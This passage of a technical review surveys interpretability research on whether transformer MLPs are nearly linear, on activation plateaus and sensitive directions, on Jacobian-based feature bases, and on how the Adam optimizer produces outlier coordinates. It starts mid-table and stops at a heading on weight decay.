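| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

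In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single MLP raises perplexity by at most 3.7 percent, or about 0.04 nats of loss. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 raises perplexity by less than 4 percent, but replacing layer 0 makes it six times as high. Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the smaller Pythia models, so the table may be missing the layers whose replacement raises perplexity most. The GPT-2 Medium row leaves out layer 0, where Balogh calls the damage catastrophic.

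Balogh suggests that GPT-2 is easier to linearize than Pythia because its MLPs run after attention, while Pythia's run in parallel with it. The two families also differ in their training data and position embeddings, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Nearly linear or merely unimportant?

If replacing an MLP with a linear map barely hurts a model's performance, the MLP may be nearly linear, or the model may not need most of what the MLP computes. Telling these apart also requires looking at the MLP's output. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measured the share of output variance that the best linear map explains (R²) in every layer of three small models. In GPT-2 small, this share is 0.95 in layer 1 and 0.996 in layer 2, but only 0.22 to 0.40 in layers 5 to 9, so the middle MLPs are far from linear.

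In two layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the best linear approximation to the MLP explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variance in its output. Yet replacing the MLP with this approximation raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points, from 19.8. Such a poor approximation can have so small an effect only if the model depends little on the details of those MLPs' outputs. Balogh's results could partly have the same explanation, and comparing them with the effect of replacing each MLP by its average output would help to test this.

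In llama-160m, a small model with gated MLPs, a linear map explained 96 percent of the variance in layer 0 but raised perplexity from about 41 to about 117. Later layers evidently depend heavily on the remaining 4 percent.

A high R² can also mislead because a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate it. In layer 2 of GPT-2 small, the overall R² is 0.996, but the median R² for individual output coordinates is only 0.16. The linear map predicts one dominant output direction well and most of the others poorly.

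GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but in layer 1 the linear share is 0.95 for GPT-2 and 0.45 for Pythia. Both models have the same exact GELU symmetries, so these can't be used to predict how close a trained layer is to a linear map. Whipp concludes that training determines this. He found nearly the same profile across layers on a novel and a book of mathematical puzzles as on Wikipedia.

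Whipp also added a quadratic term of rank 16 to the linear maps, to test whether products of a few readings could explain the variance the linear maps missed. This usually raised R² by less than 0.01 and never by more than 0.13. The curvature is therefore not concentrated in a few pairs of directions, which is unsurprising for layers with 3,072 neurons.

### Where the nonlinearity matters

An average loss can hide large errors on a few inputs. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh's linear map raises the loss by a median of 0.003 nats per token, but by 0.45 nats at the 95th percentile. An increase of 0.45 nats cuts the probability of the correct token by more than a third.

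Balogh also trained a gate for each layer, a logistic regression on the MLP's input that sends each position through either the linear map or the original MLP. In GPT-2, the gates sent 25 to 56 percent of positions through the linear map, and perplexity rose by less than 1 percent. But given one position where the linear map hurt prediction little and one where it hurt a lot, a gate ranked them correctly only 54 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At a layer where replacing the MLP entirely raises perplexity by 2 percent, sending a random 40 percent of positions through the linear map should raise it by roughly 0.8 percent. Perplexity therefore rose so little in large part because the linear map works well at these layers, even on randomly chosen positions.

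According to Balogh, where a model needs the nonlinearity depends on context rather than on the token's identity. The main evidence comes from 221 tokens for which the linear map did clearly worse than the MLP on average in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of these tokens, 149 also appeared in other articles, where the linear map was still clearly worse for only 47 and did better than the MLP for 40. The correlation between the two sets of average differences was 0.04. Some of this instability must be noise, because an average could rest on as few as ten occurrences, and a few extreme values can dominate it.

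A direct comparison gives weaker support. At layer 12, a gate that received only the token's embedding scored 0.568, and one that received only the rest of the vector scored 0.575, where 0.5 is chance. At the last layer, the scores were 0.567 and 0.605. Neither token identity nor context, as these gates use it, is therefore a good guide to whether the MLP is needed. Balogh also sorted the input vectors into 20 clusters and found none in which the MLP was consistently replaceable or consistently necessary.

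### Replacing several layers

Most of these figures are for replacing a single MLP and leaving the others intact. When Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 17.9 percent. Replacing twelve middle layers at once raised it by 246 percent.

After further training on Wikipedia, the model with four linear layers had a perplexity 13.5 percent below the original. The same amount of training with every MLP left in place lowered perplexity by 14.8 percent, so most of the gain must come from the training, although Balogh takes such gains as evidence that the MLPs had been "actively harmful". Only a version with learned mixtures of the MLPs and the linear maps did better than the model with all its MLPs, lowering perplexity by 17.3 percent.

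Errors build up in larger models too. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, replaced whole blocks of Mistral 7B, including their attention heads, with linear maps. Replacing the last block raised perplexity by 1.71, but replacing five blocks raised it by 151. Each replacement changes the vectors that reach the next block, and the R² of the linear fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the five replacements.

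For single blocks, R² rose from 0.17 at the first block to 0.93 at the last. The low value at the first block reflects attention as well as nonlinearity, because the linear map takes in the vector at only one position and can't reproduce information that attention brings from other positions.

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported a linearity score of 0.99 between the streams at successive layers. The score is this high because each layer adds a comparatively small vector to the stream, so predicting no change is already a good linear prediction. The score falls when one subtracts the incoming stream and considers only what the layer adds.

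### Linear near a given text

The phrase "locally linear" suggests that a network responds almost linearly to small changes around each text, which can be true even if the network is strongly nonlinear overall. But the phrase can also refer to something much weaker, as it does in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025). Golden takes one input and freezes the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the nonlinear factor in each activation function at their values for that input. Everything that remains is linear, and the resulting matrices reproduce the model's output vector for that input with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶.

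Freezing gives the right output but the wrong response to changes in the input. For example, SiLU(t) is t times a factor that equals 0.73 at t = 1. Freezing that factor gives 0.73t, which has the correct value at t = 1 but a slope of 0.73 instead of 0.93. Golden acknowledges that the matrices are accurate only at the chosen input, not near it. The matrices are therefore not evidence that the model responds linearly to anything.

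For any smooth function, the Jacobian gives the right response to very small changes. Experiments can show how large a change it still predicts. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) used Jacobians to build a 32-dimensional linear model of how pushes to the residual stream travel through GPT-2. They used it to predict how strongly a small push at each layer would move the final vector along a direction for a concept such as toxicity. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across layers averaged 0.995 in GPT-2 Large and 0.77 in GPT-2 Small.

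*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests larger changes to the input of one MLP in Pythia-410M, using one SAE for the MLP's input and another for its output. In 97.7 percent of pairs of input and output features, the local slope almost exactly predicted how the output feature changed when the input feature's coefficient was lowered by 1 from a typical value of 2.5. However, the method trains the SAEs to have few connections between input and output features, so in many of these pairs the input feature may have had little effect on the output feature.

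Even where the Jacobian is accurate, it can differ from one text to another. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared the Jacobians of single layers of Gemma-2-2B at different inputs. They scored similarity from 0 to 1 by comparing the main directions in which a layer's output changes. The scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, but were only about 0.5 in middle layers, even for related prompts. Two Jacobians could score 1 and still read from different input directions, so the result does not show that a layer reads from the same directions across texts.

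### Activation plateaus

Later layers behave differently when a change is large enough to turn one text's activation into another's. We can test this with two texts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". We record the residual stream at the last token in an early layer for both, then move from one vector to the other in small steps and run the remaining layers from each point. If those layers were linear, equal steps would change the output by equal amounts. For many pairs, the output instead barely changes at first, then switches abruptly, then barely changes again. The flat stretches are activation plateaus, regions around a real activation where perturbations have little effect on later layers.

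In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come from the MLPs. Holding every MLP's output at its average along the path removes them, while doing the same to the attention outputs barely changes the curves. Plateaus become flatter and the boundaries between them sharper with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. They also persist in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm's division is clearly not necessary for plateaus, although the MLPs of that version, which began as an ordinary GPT-2, could have taken over some of LayerNorm's role during fine-tuning.

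Plateaus are also a product of training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly straight curves in randomly initialized OLMo models and increasingly sharp steps as training progressed. Among trained OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had sharper steps. Some pairs of similar texts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", still gave nearly straight curves.

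Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception, but *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved along circles through pairs of vectors in the activation spaces of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and measured how fast the output changed. They usually found a barrier, a stretch where the output changed quickly, between two real activations. They typically found none between two random vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The later layers therefore respond to structure in the activations that the mean and covariance do not capture.

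### How nearly linear layers can produce a step

GPT-2 Large has clear plateaus, even though linear replacements reduce its performance only slightly. These findings are compatible because a small departure from linearity can grow when it is repeated across many layers.

Several layers that each look almost linear can together produce something close to a step. Let t be the fraction of the way between two activations, and suppose that each layer changes t to 3t² − 2t³, which leaves both ends and the midpoint unchanged. If t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line explains 98.8 percent of the variance in one layer's output. But after six layers, a point that started at 0.4 is at 0.002, and one that started at 0.6 is at 0.998.

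Real MLPs don't follow this formula, but as in the formula, their Jacobians are larger near a boundary than on the plateaus, and the effects of successive layers roughly multiply. If one MLP is replaced with a linear map, the others still form the step.

The experiments also use different inputs. Balogh and Whipp fitted and tested their maps on vectors produced by real text. A boundary lies between such vectors, in a region the residual stream may rarely enter when the model processes text. A linear map can match a step function at both ends of a path and still be wrong almost everywhere in between.

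### What this leaves of the constraint on features

Nearly linear MLPs constrain reading directions little in practice. But in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, a linear map fails to explain most of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, so mixing the neurons there would noticeably change those outputs, even if the average loss rose only a little.

On a plateau, the later layers respond weakly to small changes in the activations, and the Jacobian describes that response. Like any matrix, the Jacobian determines which quantities can be read out, but it doesn't determine a basis. Small perturbations to the activations from a single text therefore reveal little about which directions are features.

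The boundaries contain more information because their positions depend on the nonlinearities. A single neuron's boundary would reveal one reading direction, but these are not single-neuron boundaries. Janiak and colleagues found that in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between two texts, although the output crossed only one visible boundary. A boundary between two texts also may not correspond to one feature, because the texts usually differ in many ways.

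Some boundaries seem to follow a recognizable property. Finlayson and colleagues moved Llama's activations along the difference between the average English and average Chinese activation, and found a separate region of weak response for each language. They then steered the model towards Chinese by moving each activation to the point of weakest response in the Chinese region. On web text, 6.6 percent of next-token predictions were still in another script, compared with 8.2 percent for the best fixed push, so the regions help predict what steering will do. But the researchers chose the direction from averages of the activations. To show that the later layers single it out, they would have to compare it with other directions, including mixtures of several features.

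## Whether later layers respond more strongly to feature directions

Researchers can test whether later layers single out a direction by pushing an activation along it and measuring how far it moves before the output changes, then doing the same along other directions. If the output changes after a smaller push along feature directions than along any others, this test could identify features without a dictionary learned from the activations.

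### Why a feature should leave the plateau sooner

The prediction comes from theories of how a network could compute with more features than it has dimensions. Interference between features would build up from layer to layer, so the network would need to suppress it. It could do so by ignoring small changes in a feature's reading and responding only above a threshold.

For example, take 20,000 random feature directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and suppose the network does not respond to changes below 0.5 in a feature's reading, measured along that feature's direction. A push along one of the features reaches this threshold at length 0.5. A push of length t in a random direction typically changes each reading by only t/√768, or about 0.036t. The largest increase in any reading is about 0.15t, so a random push must be nearly seven times as long to reach the threshold.

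### Pushing towards another text's activation

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested whether later layers respond more strongly to feature directions in GPT-2 small. They ran 10-token snippets of web text through the model, changed the last token's activation before the second layer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They had no known feature directions, so they used the direction from one real activation to another as a substitute. They expected such a difference to involve a couple of hundred features, still far fewer than a change in a random direction would affect. For comparison, they also moved the activation towards random vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

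When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real activation towards a random vector, the output barely changed for about the first 40 degrees. This plateau did not appear when they started from random points. The output also changed sooner when they moved a real activation towards another real activation. Blending that direction with two random ones made it less effective, as one would expect if the direction were special. But two random directions are a tiny sample of the alternatives in 768 dimensions, and Heimersheim and Mendel expected some blends of the features within the difference between the two activations to work at least as well.

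Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this design. Moving from x towards y adds a multiple of y − x, and the −x term removes part of the original activation. In their tests, directions containing −x changed the output more than directions without it. They therefore switched to the difference between two unrelated activations, y₁ − y₂, and repeated the comparison halfway through the network on about 2 million tokens.

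The gap between real and Gaussian directions nearly vanished, so it evidently depended on the −x component. It is not obvious why the real directions had acted sooner in the original experiment, since both kinds contained −x. Heimersheim later wrote in a note on the original report that he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

### A fairer baseline for sparse autoencoders

The new baseline also removed an apparent anomaly in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Those random directions were spread evenly over the whole space, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 responds weakly to perturbations in such evenly spread directions. When Lee and Heimersheim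 matched the random perturbations to the covariance of real activations, their effects were generally close to those of the SAE errors, though how close varied by layer.

They then pushed activations along the directions of individual SAE features that were inactive on the text. All of these directions had larger effects than evenly spread random directions, but only some had larger effects than the covariance-matched ones. The result depended on the type of SAE and on its L0, the average number of features it uses per activation. Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects.

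Of the three types of SAE compared at an L0 of about 30, the end-to-end SAE had the directions with the weakest effect on later layers. One might expect them to have the strongest, because this type is trained to preserve the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that its directions are spread more evenly over the space. If so, the size of a response partly reflects how much real activations vary along a direction, and that variation is a poor guide to whether the direction is a feature.

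### Building activations out of SAE features

A dictionary could contain the right directions without capturing how the model combines them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features to test whether GPT-2 small responds to them as it does to real ones. In the simple version, they took a real activation's code and replaced each active feature with one that is active about equally often, keeping the coefficients. In the structured version, they also preserved the angle between the strongest feature and each of the others.

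The researchers pushed 1,000 real activations towards targets of each kind, in steps of length 0.5, and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest.

| Target of the push | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Structured SAE activation | 43.5 |
| Simple SAE activation | 49.6 |
| Gaussian random activation | 52.5 |

GPT-2 reacted to the structured targets almost as soon as to real ones. These pushes again contained −x, but all four rows share that problem. The structured targets were closer to the starting points than the simple ones, and the difference in how soon GPT-2 reacted to the two kinds narrowed when the step size was proportional to the distance.

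A second test used the artificial activations as starting points. Both kinds had weaker plateaus than real activations, and the SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. So realistic coefficients and angles to the strongest feature were not enough to reproduce the stability of a real activation.

### Contrastive directions

A contrastive direction is the difference between the average activations on two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Because the prompts are matched, the subtraction should cancel most features other than the one of interest. Preliminary experiments in 2026 used such directions for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female, in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. The researchers rotated an early activation towards each direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change in the second-to-last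 layer.

The plateau ended at much smaller angles along contrastive directions than along random ones. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, whether the features were active on the prompt, chosen at random or typical of the opposite class. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts, so they already tended to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. In Qwen, the response to the Mandarin direction peaked at about 20 degrees, where about 80 percent of the generated tokens were Mandarin.

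Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim followed this with a test that bears more directly on the choice of basis, because it compares each direction with mixtures. They rotated activations from 30 short web texts towards one candidate feature, towards another, and towards blends of the two, and recorded the angle at which the median response crossed a threshold. They assumed that the response depends on

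w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ,

where v₁ and v₂ are the components of the push along the two directions and the weights w₁ and w₂ are their sensitivities.

If p = 2 and the weights are equal, this is proportional to the squared length of the push. The plateau then ends at the same distance for every blend, and a rotated pair of directions describes the response equally well. If p is greater than 2, the plateau ends at a shorter distance along the pure directions than along their blends. Linear later layers would give a quadratic response, because the squared length of Jv is a quadratic form in v. A p above 2 therefore requires nonlinearity.

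The value of p was about 2.3 for contrastive directions across six models, and about 2 for random directions and the main directions of variation. SAE directions, tested in Gemma, had a p above 2 but below that of contrastive directions, as did directions from MELBO, a method that searches for pushes with the largest effect on later layers. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the candidates away from them.

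The SAE result qualifies the earlier one, because later layers can slightly favour an SAE direction over blends of it with other directions even if they don't respond to it much sooner than to a random direction.

The preference is small even for contrastive directions. With equal weights, an even blend has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction, which is only 1.05 times for p = 2.3. (The formula describes the sine of the angle, since the activation rotates.)

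An interaction between the two directions could produce a delay of that size without any thresholds. For example, if the response depends on the quadratic v₁² + v₂² − 0.2v₁v₂, an even blend again has to go about 5 percent further than either pure direction. A good fit with p = 2.4, like the one for wealth and gender in Gemma, therefore can't establish a preference by itself. The comparison with random directions over many pairs is better evidence. Reversing one of the two directions would also help separate the explanations, because it flips the sign of the interaction, while a real preference for the pure directions should remain.

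### Ordinary robustness and real alternatives

Plateaus and sensitive directions do not require superposition. A model that predicts text well has to make similar predictions for slight variations of a text, so its output should be stable around real activations. If it also has linear readouts along certain directions, moving an activation along one of them changes that readout a lot. Moving it the same distance in a random direction has little effect on any readout, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to all of them.

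This explains why training would favour such behaviour, but not how the network produces it. It does so at least partly through the computation of successive layers, since the difference between real and random directions disappeared when Heimersheim repeated the GPT-2 test at the last layer. But that computation could be any kind of noise suppression, including a kind unrelated to storing extra features.

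A p above 2 doesn't settle this either. If two features lie at right angles in a plane and each has its own threshold of 1, a push along either feature crosses a threshold at length 1, while an even blend of the two has to reach length √2. The feature directions have an advantage even though there are no more features than dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a quadratic response has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions, so it can't privilege all the directions that superposition needs. A higher p removes that limit, but it doesn't show that the network privileges more directions than the stream has dimensions.

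Contrastive directions have another advantage over random ones because they lead towards other real inputs. Pushing the activation of an English text towards the average Mandarin activation should eventually make the model treat the text as Mandarin, even if the difference combines script, vocabulary and many other features. The test with blends is less vulnerable to this objection because it starts from generic texts, and text can often express a blend of two concepts too. Steering Gemma along a blend of its wealth and gender directions produced completions that were both about poverty and feminine in their wording.

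A strong response shows only that a direction matters to later layers, which could respond strongly to many overlapping directions. Suppose a is the direction for "animal" and c is the direction for what distinguishes dogs, and the two are orthogonal and equally long. The procedure replaces the second direction of each pair with its component orthogonal to the first, so given a followed by a + c, it tests a and c. The result therefore can't distinguish the dictionary {a, c} from {a, a + c}.

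Measuring pushes by their length or angle also assumes an inner product, which normalization supplies in these models.

### A basis built from Jacobians

Instead of testing candidates one by one, researchers could try to compute a whole basis from the response of later layers. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards:

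1. Find the main directions of variation in a layer's activations, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. Compute the Jacobian from this layer to the next layer's features at many data points, and stack all these matrices into one tall matrix.
3. Rotate the activations to align with the singular vectors of that matrix, drop the directions that hardly affect the next layer, and scale the others by their importance.

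The covariance and the Jacobians define two inner products on the same space. Together they determine a set of axes, just as two Hessians could determine the reading directions of an MLP. If the singular values all differ, these axes are unique up to sign and do not depend on the layer's original coordinates. The method therefore produces a basis from both downstream reading and the statistics of the activations. Whether the basis vectors are meaningful features has to be tested empirically.

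In small image classifiers, later layers partly singled out feature directions. Bushnaq and colleagues tested a new basis that needed fewer interactions between layers than the main directions of variation did, in every layer and for all five random seeds. One direction in this basis separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the classifier's own output. In one network, setting this feature to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent.

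The results were mixed for transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Across five middle layers, one per seed, the researchers found about 14 irrelevant features among the main directions of variation and 3 in the new basis. But the new features were no easier to interpret, and their interactions through the MLP were sparser in only three of the five models.

The method did not work as intended in GPT-2 small or in TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories. In GPT-2, the first four directions tracked the token's position in the text, but a random sample of the others had no clear meaning. The main directions of variation gave very similar results. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions while raising the loss by less than 0.1, and the method's basis did only slightly better.

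Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that language models have more features than dimensions, in which case no basis could contain them all. Other limits of the method could matter too. Its directions must be at right angles after the rescaling, and it combines the Jacobians into a quadratic summary, which loses the thresholds that the theory of error correction relies on.

### Directions linked to words

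*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, avoids the limit on the number of directions by using one reading direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Each direction, called a J-lens vector, is a row of the unembedding multiplied by an average Jacobian, as in the earlier study of the Assistant persona. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over a thousand prompts and over effects at the same and later positions. The product of a J-lens vector with the stream estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to produce the vector's token, now or later.

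The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the reading for "spider" was high in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" component for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

To see whether these directions matter more than others, they also derived concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens. They split each vector into a sparse sum of J-lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-lens part produced the intended answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-lens readings at their original values throughout the network.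 This comparison is more informative than showing that one vector can steer a model, because both parts come from the same concept vector and the part with less variance has the larger effect.

In the middle layers, the next MLP's weights also amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as evenly spread random directions. They gave no such boost to the output directions of individual neurons. The more an SAE direction aligned with J-lens vectors, the more they amplified it. These results are partly unsurprising, because evenly spread directions are the weak baseline that Lee and Heimersheim warned about, and multiplying by the average Jacobian already tilts each J-lens vector towards directions that later layers are sensitive to.

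The study also identified attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another without confusing them. It found no comparable set of heads for a randomly rotated copy of the vectors, even though the rotation preserved all the angles between them. Disabling the heads reduced the rate at which the model could report an injected concept from 54 to 9 percent, but changed its top next-token prediction at only 5 percent of positions.

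Even so, the J-lens vectors do not single out a basis, because they form an overcomplete dictionary, so the same activation can be written as many different combinations of them. Gurnee and colleagues choose among these combinations by allowing only positive coefficients and usually no more than 25 vectors. Each J-lens vector is computed by mapping one vocabulary token's unembedding vector back through the average Jacobian, a fixed matrix at each layer, so concepts that take several tokens to express have no vector of their own. In some layers, the SAE directions most aligned with the lens were amplified even more than the J-lens vectors, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens only partly captures the model's own directions.

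In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports failing to replicate them on GPT-2, a much smaller model. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared format, but he does not consider the J-lens a canonical way to find them. He is less convinced by some of the structural findings.

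According to Nanda, the format is shared because many components need to write and read the same concept, and it is efficient for them all to use the same direction. Any direction would work as long as they all use it. Training might settle on one near the concept's output token because updates from many different texts reinforce that direction, while the updates' other effects cancel out.

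## Why trained models favour some coordinate axes anyway

A transformer computes the same function after any rotation of its residual stream, so the function can't explain why a single coordinate would differ from a random direction. Training must therefore explain why, in trained models, a few coordinates take far larger values than the rest and individual coordinates match those of other models slightly better than random directions do.

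### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues looked for the same effect in their 200-million-parameter model. They called a value an outlier if its size exceeded 6, and counted the coordinates that produced at least one outlier over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280.

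A network may well have some large features, but it is odd for them to lie along the coordinate axes. A feature in a random direction spreads over all 1280 coordinates, and each receives only about 1/√1280, or 1/36, of the feature's size.

The kurtosis test described earlier needs no threshold. If features point in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3. This is because one can draw a random direction by drawing each coordinate from a Gaussian and rescaling, and sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian. A single outlier can make the kurtosis much larger. If 1,279 entries come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the last entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, about 0.56 in each, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

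### Training with built-in rotations

Elhage and colleagues first tested whether LayerNorm was responsible, because its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate both depend on the axes. They trained a model with RMSNorm and one gain shared by all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Another possible cause was floating-point arithmetic. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping its large features in their own coordinates. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the forward pass doesn't rely on this arrangement.

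Rounding could still matter during training. Researchers tested this by training two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the components that read from and write to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates that the MLPs read |
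|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Well above 3 | Well above 3 |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers followed the axes of the weight matrices instead of those of the residual stream. The outliers nearly vanished when each layer had its own rotation, because no two layers then had the same axes. A single layer therefore has only a small effect, and large outliers require many layers to use the same axes. After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer, but they did not train a model without it.

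### Why gradient descent respects rotations and Adam does not

Let V be a write map and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. If a rotation A changes the stream's coordinates, the write map becomes AV and its gradient becomes AG. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

AV − ηAG = A(V − ηG),

which is the rotated version of the original network's next write map. The same holds for the read maps, so two networks that start as rotated copies remain rotated copies throughout training. Momentum doesn't change this, because it only adds up past gradients. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians of equal variance, every rotated version of a starting point is equally likely. No axis can then be systematically special at the end. (This assumes that the normalization has no separate gain for each coordinate.)

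Adam divides each entry of the averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of that entry's square. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. This is why the direction of Adam's first step depended on the axes in the earlier two-dimensional example. Only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs leaves Adam's behaviour unchanged.

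A version of Adam with one running average for all entries respects rotations, so adaptive step sizes alone do not cause the preference for some axes. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) points out that standard Adam also scales every coordinate nearly equally when gradients are far below the small constant added to its divisor.

Singh tested the effect inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged. Two transformers that differed only by such rotations diverged at Adam's first step. By the end of training, the relative distance between their query-key products W_QᵀW_K was 56 percent, so the choice of axes had changed what the heads computed, not just how they stored it.

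### Changing the optimizer

In a 2024 follow-up to the rotation experiments, two researchers used Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum to train the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

This strongly suggests that Adam is responsible, but the two optimizers differ in more than how they treat rotations. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, isolated the rotation difference with an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the resulting step back. The table gives their results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, RMSNorm, and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing.

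| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230 | 26.6 |
| Adam | One shared | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One shared | 71 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | One shared | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | One shared | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

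With a shared gain, moving Adam's calculation to another basis, as OrthoAdam does, removes the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. The same was true of larger models. At 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis for tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0, with no loss in performance.

The last row shows that Adam's axes are not the only possible cause. Training adjusts a separate normalization gain for each coordinate, which also breaks the rotation symmetry, even though the function doesn't determine these gains. But outliers can appear without separate gains. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), kurtosis rose by more than four orders of magnitude with every normalization tested, and it rose highest in the model without trainable gains.

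When Kaul and colleagues used the ordinary softmax with OrthoAdam and a shared gain, kurtosis at later tokens fell from about 142 to 20, but at the first token it remained at 446. Softmax acts on attention scores, and rotating the stream doesn't change them, so softmax can't favour the stream's axes by itself. Some other preference for axes must have survived in the training procedure.

How Adam produces outliers is also unclear. Breaking the symmetry allows axes to become special, but a calculation suggests that Adam should favour directions spread across many coordinates. Suppose the loss pushes a bias vector along a direction u of length 1. Adam's first step has size η in every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, so it advances along u by η times the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. This distance is η if u is an axis, but almost 29η for a typical random direction in 1,280 dimensions.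 The outliers must therefore depend on something this first step doesn't capture. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights act on the outlier coordinates, which shows where the growth happens but doesn't explain what causes it.

### Weight decay

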